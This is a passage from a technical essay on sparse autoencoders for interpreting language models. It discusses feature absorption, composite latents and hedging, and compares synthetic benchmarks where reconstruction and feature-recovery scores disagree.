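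The results on both scores are as follows. All the language-model rows are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents.

| Remedy | Tested on | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | Toy data, 10 features in 9 dimensions | Gone | Error no longer zero |
| Matryoshka (Bussmann and colleagues) | L0 of 40 | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK | Explained variance 70%, against 72% |
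| OrtSAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | L0 of 70 | 65% lower than traditional autoencoders | Slightly below BatchTopK, about 2% above Matryoshka |
| C²R (Jin and colleagues) | L0 of 60 to 120 | Below BatchTopK and OrtSAE, above Matryoshka | About equal to BatchTopK in its effect on the model's predictions |

Matryoshka training reduces absorption the most but has the largest drawbacks, including about 50% more training time. C²R reconstructs well partly because Jin and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that did not harm fidelity. Doubling the penalty reduced absorption further, but reconstruction began to get worse. Ranking these methods by a sparsity–fidelity plot would put Matryoshka training last, even though it has the least absorption.

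*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. This targets the cause of absorption, but it can't separate features that always occur together, such as the word "short" and its first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns parent–child pairs explicitly. Firing patterns alone are a poor guide to these pairs. In one Matryoshka autoencoder, a latent had a coverage score of 0.98 with a supposed parent but represented an unrelated concept. The method therefore also requires the parent to help reconstruct the child's inputs.

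### Is an absorbed code a mistake?

One could argue that absorption is good compression. The reconstruction is exact, and the code is shorter because it leaves out what the child latent already implies. Anyone who sees the "short" latent fire can work out that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might help find hierarchies, since it leaves a recognisable mismatch between encoder and decoder.

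But the shortest code also depends on the price of an active latent, which the researcher sets. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, work this out for a related case, in which a single latent for a family, such as fruit, replaces the latents for its members. (They call this absorption too, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones.) Suppose k members are active at once, and each consists of the shared direction plus a part of its own of size α. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when

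λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For two members with α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5. The data are the same on both sides, so a change of code there gives no information about which features the network has.

Absorption matters in practice because people use latents one at a time. Someone who monitors a model with a deception latent needs to know when it fails to fire, but an absorbed latent looks reliable on every input where it fires. The exceptions are harmless only to someone who already has a list of them, and for most concepts there are no labels to make one from. The same gaps affect interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best autoencoders the average effect was good, but the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others.

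Whether the planted dictionary is the right standard depends on which directions the network uses. In synthetic data, the experimenter decides that a child is a separate direction added to its parent. If a language model stored "short" as one indivisible direction, a latent along that direction would be correct. The test on latent 1085 is evidence against this for spelling. The model's answer depended almost entirely on the latent's S component, so the model was using the first letter separately from the word.

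## Composite latents: one latent for several features

Absorption requires a feature that never fires without another. Features that fire independently can also end up sharing a latent, for two opposite reasons. An autoencoder with spare latents can give a common combination of features its own latent. An autoencoder with too few latents has to leave some features out, and it reconstructs better when its latents include small components of the missing features.

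### Three colours and three shapes

Suppose each input describes one object with one of three colours and one of three shapes. The six planted directions are perpendicular, colour and shape are independent, and every active feature has magnitude 1. That gives nine equally common inputs and a true L0 of 2.

Six atomic latents, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct every input with two latents active at a time, while nine composite latents, one for each kind of object, can do it with one active at a time. The composite latent for red circles points along (red + circle)/√2. Its encoder adds the red and circle components and subtracts 1, so the result is positive for a red circle and zero or less for the other eight kinds of object.

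| Dictionary | Latents | Explained variance at L0 limit 1 | Explained variance at L0 limit 2 | Sum of latent values per input | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Composite | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Each composite has a cosine of 0.71 with its colour and its shape and 0 with every other feature, so no one-to-one matching can give an MCC above 0.71. The composites are also poor detectors. For example, the red-circle latent fires only when red is present, but it fires on just a third of the inputs that contain red.

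At an L0 of 1, the composites score far better than the atomic latents on a sparsity–fidelity plot. Adding a decoder offset that supplies the average shape raises the atomic dictionary's explained variance only to 0.5. The composite dictionary's extra width doesn't fully explain the gap, because six composites that cover six of the nine objects have an average error of 0.5 at this L0, compared with 1 for the six atomic latents without an offset.

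When L0 is too low, raising it to the true value removes the advantage of mixed latents. But here the two dictionaries reconstruct equally well at an L0 limit of 2, and the composites still use only one latent per input. An L1 penalty also favours the composites, because their activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2.

Varying magnitudes help the atomic dictionary, as they did for nested features. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a composite leaves an average error of 0.02, so the atomic dictionary reconstructs better at a limit of 2, with an explained variance of 1 against 0.98. At a limit of 1 it still reconstructs much worse, with an error of about 0.85.

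### Till's argument about rare features

Till (2024) described this incentive in a LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, and pointed out that latents for combinations can also take the place of latents for rare features. In Till's example, an autoencoder has three latents for three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder could use its latents for feature 1, feature 2 and their combination, leaving none for feature 3.

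Whether replacing feature 3's latent with the combination latent lowers the average loss depends on how often the features occur. Suppose all magnitudes are 1, feature 3 occurs alone and the L1 penalty weight is 0.2. Allowing for shrinkage, the combination latent lowers the loss by 0.107 on each input that contains features 1 and 2, and losing the latent for feature 3 raises it by 0.81 on each input that contains feature 3. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss once the joint inputs are more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. With TopK and k = 1, the loss falls by 1 on each joint input and rises by 1 on each feature-3 input, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss whenever joint inputs are more common than feature-3 inputs. That loss is pure reconstruction error, so the wrong dictionary would also look better on a plot of reconstruction error at this L0.

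A fourth latent could restore feature 3. But Till notes that if features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the autoencoder may use the extra latent to represent the same two features in a different ratio. In that case, widening the dictionary adds more versions of common combinations while the rare feature stays missing.

Till used this to reinterpret feature splitting. Anthropic had found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an autoencoder with 512 latents, and separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra in one with 16,384. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the network's own features are even more fine-grained. Till proposed instead that the network has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the autoencoder learns their combinations. If those features are perpendicular, "the" plus mathematics and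 "the" plus physics have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which fits the clusters of similar latents that Anthropic saw. Under both explanations, wider autoencoders should have more and narrower latents, so we can't tell which is right from splitting alone.

The post proposes a penalty on the cosines between latents, an idea OrtSAE later developed, but contains no experiments. It predicts that reconstruction would get much worse if the network's true directions were not close to perpendicular. A commenter reported a quick test on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, in which the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 at about 17 and 18. The drop is small, but the test doesn't show that the new latents are closer to the network's features.

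### Four features in a plane

A few weeks later, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used four features in two groups, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. Each input contained one feature from each group, with magnitudes between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the four features into two hidden numbers, and the researchers trained L1 autoencoders on those numbers. The network had stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions at right angles to the first pair.

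When the two magnitudes on an input were always equal, the autoencoders mostly learned composites, and only one run in a set of five recovered even a single planted direction. When the magnitudes were independent, composites appeared at almost every learning rate and penalty weight. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty recovered the planted directions, but other runs reached a lower loss with composites.

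The first result is less damaging than it looks, because the autoencoder's training data contains nothing that identifies the planted axes. With equal magnitudes, every input lies on a diagonal between an x direction and a y direction. A commenter made this point, and the post's author agreed that the dataset's real features were not the intended ones.

With independent magnitudes a and b, the inputs fill a square evenly, and two active latents can reconstruct any of them exactly, whether they are the planted latents along the axes or composites along the diagonals. The planted latents' values sum to a + b, which averages 1, while the composites' values sum to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The L1 penalty is therefore slightly lower for the composites, even though both dictionaries have zero error and the same L0. If only one latent can fire, the average error is 0.083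 for the composites and 0.167 for the planted latents.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders found the planted directions, but no setting did so reliably. The objective favours the planted directions on this data, because a diagonal dictionary needs two active latents to represent a feature that occurs alone. Over all inputs, the latents' values average 0.77 for four diagonal latents and 0.63 for the planted ones. The runs that ended on composites therefore failed to find a better solution. Till made a similar criticism of the first experiment, where few runs reached the diagonal solution that the loss favours.

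The cosine penalty didn't help in this setting. Both the planted directions and the diagonals form two opposite pairs at right angles, so the penalty is the same for both. In the colour and shape example, the penalty would differ between the dictionaries, because two composites that share a colour have a cosine of 0.5.

### Taking decoder directions apart

If a latent is a composite, its direction is a sum of simpler directions, and a second autoencoder, or meta-autoencoder, might find them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Bussmann (2025) trained meta-autoencoders on the decoder directions of autoencoders for language models. In the colour and shape example, a meta-autoencoder would train on the nine composite directions. It could reconstruct them exactly at an L0 of 2 with six latents, one for each planted colour and shape.

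On language models, Leask and Bussmann found that latents in a large autoencoder often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Their other technique, stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these latents improve the smaller autoencoder, which shows that it was missing information. Others can replace existing latents that behave similarly. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the latents of large ones are not atomic. Leask and Bussmann conclude that no size gives a unique and complete list of units, and they recommend either looking for other methods or choosing the size that suits the task.

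However, the decomposition uses only geometry. An absorbing latent also splits into a parent and a child, so a successful split doesn't show which process produced the latent. A network might also store two related concepts along similar directions and still read each as one unit. The meta-autoencoder also needs its own width and L0, which can be wrong in all the ways described above.

More recent work provides stronger evidence for stable units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents had a match at every larger size they trained. So many matches would be surprising if wider dictionaries mainly replaced general latents with combinations. But a common composite could also be stable across sizes, so a match doesn't show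 that a latent represents a single feature.

### Too few latents

Hedging in a dictionary that is too small comes from the same pressure as mixing at a low L0, but the pressure is stronger. When L0 is slightly too low, a feature's latent doesn't fire on some of the inputs that contain the feature. A feature with no latent lacks one on every input, so its full magnitude is left for correlated latents to reconstruct. The initial pressure is roughly ten times as strong as in the five-feature experiment at an L0 of 1.8.

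In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on two perpendicular, nested features. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those and no others. The latent learned a mix of both features, with a child component about a quarter as large as the parent component. The earlier formula for the best tilt gives 13° and a ratio of 0.24. By the same calculation, the tilt lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038, while the latent fires on the same inputs as before. On a plot of error against L0, the tilted latent would therefore look better than a correct one at the same L0.

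A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the child's component from the latent, because that component doesn't make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent removed the mixing when features were only correlated or anti-correlated, even with a weak penalty. When features are nested, a second latent leads to absorption instead. The table contrasts mixing with absorption, as Chanin and colleagues do, and adds the combination latents from Till's argument.

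| | Combination latents | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| What the data must contain | Features that often fire together | A feature that fires only with another | Any correlation between features |
| Features without a latent | Sometimes rare ones | None | The one that leaks in |
| Encoder and decoder of the affected latent | Can match | Differ | Contain the same mixture |
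| Effect of more latents | Usually worse | Worse | Better |

Hedging mixes features into both the encoder and the decoder, which makes it measurable in a language model. Chanin and colleagues took a trained autoencoder, added 64 latents and kept training. As a control, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose components that now belong to the new latents. The hedging degree is the average size of this change along the new latents' directions, minus its size along 64 random directions. Absorption would mostly change the parent's encoder, so it shouldn't affect the measure.

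On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Very low L0 also increased it for BatchTopK, though much less than narrow width did. In a case study with one added latent, the new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of that direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use to link style sheets and other files. The hedging degree detects only the features that the new latents learn, so it doesn't measure the total amount of mixing.

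Width also changes which L0 is best, so when two widths are compared at the same L0, at least one of them is not at its best L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for 50 features, latents still mixed features at the best L0 of 7.6, because an average of 3.4 active features per input had no latent, which no choice of L0 can fix.

Matryoshka training reduces absorption but leaves some hedging, as the nested pair showed. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by weighting the loss of each prefix. In toy data with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents. But when the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three, and the best compromise left slight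 absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Both tests started from the correct solution, so they show whether it is stable under training but not whether training would find it.

How much hedging matters depends on how much error is acceptable. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too few latents still approximately recovers the most common features if the sparsity is right and, for any two features, each sometimes fires without the other. A second theorem extends this, with an adjustment, to nested features. They count a direction as recovered if its cosine with the true one exceeds a threshold. The latent tilted by 13° has a cosine of 0.97 and would pass most thresholds. Such a tilt is probably harmless for naming what a latent represents, but it could matter more for steering.

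### Is a composite latent an error?

The MCC of 0.71 in the colour and shape example depends on which features the experimenter planted. With fixed magnitudes, choosing a colour and a shape independently produces the same inputs as choosing one of nine objects at random. If the experimenter had planted the nine objects instead, the composites would match the ground truth and have an MCC of 1.

The directions do contain some evidence for the first recipe. Nine unrelated directions would span nine dimensions, but these span only five, and changing a circle into a square adds the same vector whatever the colour. Describing the data with six directions is therefore shorter, and a selection rule based on description length could take this into account. However, the data don't uniquely determine these six directions, because adding any small vector to every colour and subtracting it from every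 shape leaves all nine sums unchanged. Only inputs with a colour alone, or with magnitudes that vary independently, rule out such shifts.

A rule that chose the dictionary with the least correlated latents would choose the composites over the atomic latents. Colour is independent of shape, but red and blue exclude each other and have a correlation of −0.5. Any two of the nine composites also exclude each other, but each composite is rarer, so their correlation is only −0.125. Averaged over all pairs, the size of the correlation is 0.2 for the atomic latents and 0.125 for the composites. The atomic latents are independent only between the colour group and the shape group, so a test for independence can detect this only if it is given the groups.

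Peng and colleagues give a stricter criterion, which extends Hillar and Sommer's kind of uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. K is the largest number of features active on any input. For directions that don't overlap too much, the main condition is again that every set of K features occurs together, with magnitudes that vary freely enough. If so, no other dictionary of this kind, however large, can describe all inputs exactly with fewer than K active latents on every input. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active latents on some input. The colour and shape data break the condition in two ways, because two colours never occur together and the magnitudes are fixed. Letting the magnitudes vary freely is enough to prevent an exact description with one latent per input, because no finite number of composite directions can cover every ratio of red to circle.

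Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". The person is pushed towards separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" only if their vocabulary is limited. An autoencoder with spare latents can have one each for "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", use the composite for the common case, and still describe a lone tree with one latent.

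A more practical test uses combinations that never occur in training. Suppose the training data has no blue squares, so the composite dictionary has latents for only eight objects. The table gives the squared errors, computed with no offset and the best nonnegative latent values.

| Dictionary | L0 limit | Error on the eight training objects | Error on a blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
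| Atomic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Composite | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Composite | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Activating more composites reduces the error a little, to 0.67 with four. The error can't reach zero, because every composite other than the missing one adds a colour or shape the object doesn't have. So at an L0 of 1, the ranking by reconstruction error reverses between familiar and new combinations. You can run this test without a list of planted features, as long as you can withhold combinations.

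A failure on new combinations could also come from the encoder. In the earlier example of two features that never occur together, the encoder relied on their exclusivity and would incorrectly encode an input containing both. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes a sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoding, which it calls amortised inference, from searching for the best sparse code for each input separately. Running such a search with the autoencoder's decoder directions would show whether the dictionary or the encoder causes the failure.

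A related check is whether the latents active on a combination of features can be predicted from those active on its parts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes toy data for this, with 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each present independently on 20% of inputs. In the colour and shape example, the atomic dictionary passes because a red circle activates the red latent and the circle latent. The composite dictionary fails because red alone and a circle alone each give every encoder a reading of zero or less, so neither activates a latent, but a red circle does.

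These tests favour the atomic dictionary because its parts recombine, but a network can still have a true feature for a particular combination. If a driving model learned to brake for red octagons, but not for other red or octagonal things, a direction for stop signs would be a true feature of that model, even if colours and shapes combined freely elsewhere. Till's definition allows for such features, since it requires that switching a true feature on or off change the network's output in an understandable way. In these toy datasets no later layer uses the activations, so the experimenter's list of planted features has to take the place of that test.

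## Synthetic benchmarks with thousands of features

The examples so far have between two and a few dozen planted features, so each isolates one mechanism. With thousands of features, all the mechanisms can act at once, and researchers can compare whole architectures. Two such tests appeared in February 2026. In both, some autoencoders reconstructed the data far better than they recovered the features, but the tests differed on which architecture recovered features best.

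### The SynthSAEBench data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard dataset for *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. It was generated with the optional step that reduces overlaps, and the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. For N random directions in D dimensions, the average cosine with the closest neighbour is roughly √(2 ln N / D). The paper prints this formula without the 2, which would give 0.11 here and doesn't match the paper's figures.

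Firing rates fall with the square root of a feature's rank, from 40% for the most common feature to a minimum of 0.05%. Average magnitudes fall from 5 to 4. Two-thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Only one child of a parent can fire at a time, and its magnitude rises and falls with the parent's. Features' firing is also weakly and randomly correlated across the whole dataset.

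Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples of this data. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. For L1 and JumpReLU, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach the target L0, so that all five architectures could be compared at the same L0.

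### Opposite orders for reconstruction and recovery

Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka autoencoders explained much less variance but had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were between them on all three scores and close to each other, with nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. On a sparsity–fidelity plot, JumpReLU and BatchTopK would therefore have correctly appeared nearly tied, but matching pursuit would have appeared better than Matryoshka. Most architectures varied too little between seeds to see on the plots, so noise doesn't explain the reversal.

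Even the two recovery scores don't always agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the same data, one for each combination of the five architectures and seven L0 values. Their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For most architectures, F1 peaked at a particular L0 and then fell, while MCC stayed high as L0 rose further. A latent can keep the right direction while firing on too many inputs. In the original sweep, a higher L0 did increase recall, but it reduced precision.

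The prefixes of the Matryoshka autoencoders had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes exactly match the numbers of features in the top three levels of the trees. This is a caveat to the Matryoshka result, because nobody could match the prefixes this way for a language model without knowing how many general concepts there are. At low L0 the Matryoshka autoencoders lost their lead, apparently because many latents almost stopped firing. An auxiliary loss for each prefix reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

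No autoencoder came close to an F1 of 1. To see how well a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had a mean F1 of 0.974. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a threshold, as a JumpReLU autoencoder does for each latent, so an encoder of this form could detect the features much better than the trained ones did. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 must come from the training objective or from where training stops, although the probes were also trained with labels and had thresholds tuned for F1.

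### How matching pursuit gains from overlap

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, keeping the number of features at 16,384 and training every autoencoder at an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other architectures but rose for matching pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit overfits the overlap between features.

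For example, suppose the planted directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the first two features are active at magnitude 1, so the input is x = (1, 1). The correct code uses the first two latents and reconstructs x exactly. Suppose a TopK encoder with k = 2 and a two-step matching pursuit both use the planted dictionary. The input's projections onto the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.4, so both methods choose the third latent first, although its feature is absent.

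| Method | Latents and values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 1 at 1.0, 2 at 1.0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| TopK | 3 at 1.4, 1 at 1.0 | (2.12, 0.84) | 1.28 |
| Matching pursuit | 3 at 1.4, 2 at 0.16 | (1.12, 1) | 0.014 |

Both methods report one absent feature and miss one that is present. With TopK, this mistake causes a large reconstruction error, so training would push the weights away from it. Matching pursuit subtracts the third latent's contribution before choosing the next one, which then removes nearly all of the resulting error. Its code is just as wrong as TopK's, but with so little error left, training would barely correct it.

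The number of dimensions matters because a large dictionary always has some latents that happen to line up with any given vector. Suppose k latents have an average squared cosine of c² with a vector and are otherwise unrelated to each other. Their sum, suitably scaled, explains a share of about

kc² / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

of the vector's squared length. The table applies this to the 25 best-aligned of 4,096 random directions, which have nothing to do with any planted feature. The last column assumes that each step of matching pursuit does as well as its first one, so it is an upper estimate.

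| Dimensions | Cosine between nearest planted features | Explained by 25 random latents chosen at once | Explained by 25 steps of matching pursuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 45% | 72% |
| 768 | 0.15 | 21% | 34% |
| 1,536 | 0.10 | 12% | 19% |

With fewer dimensions, a dictionary that has learned nothing reconstructs more of the input, and matching pursuit can benefit the most from this. Other architectures could benefit too, but interference between features also grows, and it hurts them more because their encoders compute every latent from the input at once.

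The experiment doesn't show whether the objective is at fault or training missed a better solution, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report matching pursuit's reconstruction error when it uses the planted directions. Latents that stop firing can't be the cause, since no latents stopped firing in any of their matching pursuit runs.

### Changing the data

The reversal could depend on details of the dataset, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one property at a time and kept L0 at 25 in nearly all runs.

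| Property changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strength of the random correlations | With stronger correlations, explained variance rose for all but Matryoshka, F1 fell slightly and MCC changed inconsistently |
| Number of independent correlation patterns, 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Firing rates, with L0 scaled to match | Same order; explained variance rose with L0 only for matching pursuit |
| Spread of each feature's magnitude, 0.5 to 10 | With a larger spread, MCC rose, while F1 and explained variance fell |
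| Deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root | Same order; L1 did poorly on all scores |

Correlation had the effect that mixing features at a low L0 would produce, but the effect was small, probably because overlap and hierarchy matter more in this data.

According to the paper, Matryoshka autoencoders recover the planted features best and matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct best in every variant. But in the runs with a large spread of magnitudes, the L1 autoencoder had the highest MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. With a spread of 10 and an average magnitude of 4 or 5, a feature's strongest firings are several times larger than usual, which makes its direction easy to find. Many of its other firings are too weak to tell apart from interference, which would explain the fall in F1. The choice between MCC and F1 can therefore change which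 architecture looks best.

The deeper trees still had 128 roots, which is also the size of the first Matryoshka prefix. Changing the number of roots, or choosing prefixes at random, would show how much of the Matryoshka lead depends on these two numbers matching.

### Four times as many features as latents

The autoencoders had a quarter as many latents as the data had features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The ratio affects the scores in several ways.

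Neither MCC nor F1 penalises a narrow dictionary for the features it leaves out. Chanin built a perfect reference autoencoder for this data from the 4,096 most common planted directions, and it scores 1 on both metrics even though it omits the other 12,288 features. The scores therefore measure how pure the latents are, not how much of the data they cover. If recovery meant the share of planted features that have a close latent, the same autoencoder would score 25%.

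Explained variance penalises missing features. If firing rates fall with the square root of rank, the 4,096 most common features account for between half and two-thirds of all firings, depending on how the curve is scaled to its stated limits. A dictionary of exactly those features would explain about that share of the variance, and a dictionary of the same size could explain more only by hedging. At this width, part of the conflict between reconstruction and recovery therefore comes from the benchmark's design.

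By the same estimate, a perfect narrow dictionary would have an L0 of about 17 to 23, well below the true L0 of 34. This fits the finding that an L0 of about 25 suited most of the architectures, and the earlier experiment with 25 latents for 50 features, where the best L0 was also below the true one.

The trees make recovery harder still, because hedging is strongest when a child fires only with its parent and has no latent of its own. If features are ranked from most to least common, the first 4,096 are the top three levels of all the trees and about a sixth of the lowest level. Most third-level parents therefore have all their children outside the dictionary.

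Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this mixing is the problem they want to solve and not a flaw in the benchmark, since autoencoders on language models presumably face it too. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the results harder to explain, because a low score could come from the width, the trees or the overlap, and they report no runs with 16,384 latents. The advantage of matching pursuit may also depend on the width. When a third or more of the active features have no latent, their contribution acts like a random vector relative to the dictionary, and matching pursuit is good at fitting random vectors.

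### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this complication by using as many latents as features. The 3,200 features have random directions in 100 dimensions and fire independently, with about 20 active on each input on average. In one version, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, firing rates range from 6% down to about one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The autoencoders have a target L0 of 20, which matches the average number of active features. A feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

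| | Equal firing rates | Unequal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 0.67 | about 0.71 |
| Features they recovered | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7–9% |
| Features TopK recovered | 99.9% | 43% |

With unequal rates, TopK also had an explained variance of about 0.71. An autoencoder that recovered 43% of the features therefore reconstructed about as well as three that recovered less than a tenth, though reconstruction and recovery don't rank the autoencoders in opposite orders here.

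The recovery percentages count rare and common features equally, which understates how well the autoencoders did in the unequal case. They mostly found the most common features. If they found exactly the most common 7–9%, those features account for 50–59% of all firings. The most common 43% account for about 99% of firings, so TopK may have found nearly all the features that appeared often enough in its training data to matter.

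The formula for random latents suggests that an untrained dictionary can reach an explained variance of about 0.64 in this setting, close to the 0.67 that the paper describes as reasonably strong reconstruction. Of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 best aligned with an input have an average squared cosine of about 0.08 with it, and together they explain about 1.6/2.5, or 64%, of the variance. An encoder made of the same random directions, scaled down by a constant, can choose and weight them in one pass. The three architectures that recovered almost nothing therefore reconstructed only slightly better than an untrained dictionary with the right scale. Explained variance would have to be well above 0.64 to count as high here. The paper also compares trained autoencoders with partly random ones, but only on real networks.

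### Is that setting too hard?

A rough rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes from few measurements, is that recovering k active features out of N takes on the order of k ln(N/k) dimensions. Here that is 20 × ln 160, or about 101, and the data has 100 dimensions. The setting is therefore at the boundary of what can be recovered, or past it if the rule's unspecified constant is above 1, as it usually is for practical methods.

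That concerns finding the codes when the directions are known. With 20 active features the correct code is still unique, but an encoder with a single matrix multiplication is unlikely to find it. If all magnitudes are 1 and the encoder uses the planted directions, the other active features add noise to each reading with a standard deviation of about √(k/D). The last column of the table shows how many absent features then have a higher reading than a typical active one.

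| Data | Features | Dimensions | Active | k ln(N/k) | Absent features that read above a typical active one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | 40 |
| *SynthSAEBench*, standard | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | 0.02 |
| *SynthSAEBench*, fewest dimensions | 16,384 | 256 | 34 | 210 | 50 |

In *Sanity Checks*, about 40 absent features have readings large enough to compete with those of the 20 present ones, so even an autoencoder with all the right directions would select many wrong latents. Changing the encoder weights wouldn't help much when all features are equally common and point in random directions. In the standard *SynthSAEBench* data, wrong readings this large almost never occur, which is consistent with the probes' F1 of 0.974.

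The directions can still be learned in this setting, since TopK learned 99.9% of them when the firing rates were equal. An autoencoder averages over millions of inputs, so it can find a direction even when many individual codes are wrong. The other three architectures therefore failed because of their design or their training. The paper's explanation is that a strict limit on every input leaves less room for other solutions than a limit that holds only on average. This is plausible but untested, and a little surprising, because the number of active features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK leaves nearly a tenth of the active features without a latent.

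### The same benchmark with a different winner

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests its four architectures on the *SynthSAEBench* data. It scores recovery as the average cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
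| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In absolute terms, these numbers confirm the paper's claim that high explained variance can go with low recovery. But the two scores rank the architectures in the same order at k = 20, and at k = 100 the only difference is that JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied on both scores, swap places. Choosing by explained variance would have selected the autoencoder with the best recovery.

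Many of TopK's latents at k = 20 probably combine features, such as parents with their children, which would help it reconstruct well without having the right features. By a rough calculation, an autoencoder that had the planted directions and kept the 20 strongest of 34 active features would explain about 70% of the variance, but TopK explained 90%. TopK still recovered more of the planted features than the other three.

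Matryoshka ranks last on recovery here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. Several differences could explain this. The recovery scores differ, because an average over all planted features rewards coverage and MCC rewards purity. *Sanity Checks* used the hyperparameters of its own synthetic test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned several settings to this data and added the auxiliary loss for each Matryoshka prefix. The L0 values also differ, with k = 100 nearly three times the true L0 and k = 20 in the range where Matryoshka latents tend to die. The original sweep didn't include TopK, so the two sets of results can't show whether TopK would beat a well-tuned Matryoshka autoencoder. Because the two groups got opposite orders on the same data, the order of architectures is probably less certain than the small spread between seeds suggests.

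### When a stronger encoder helps

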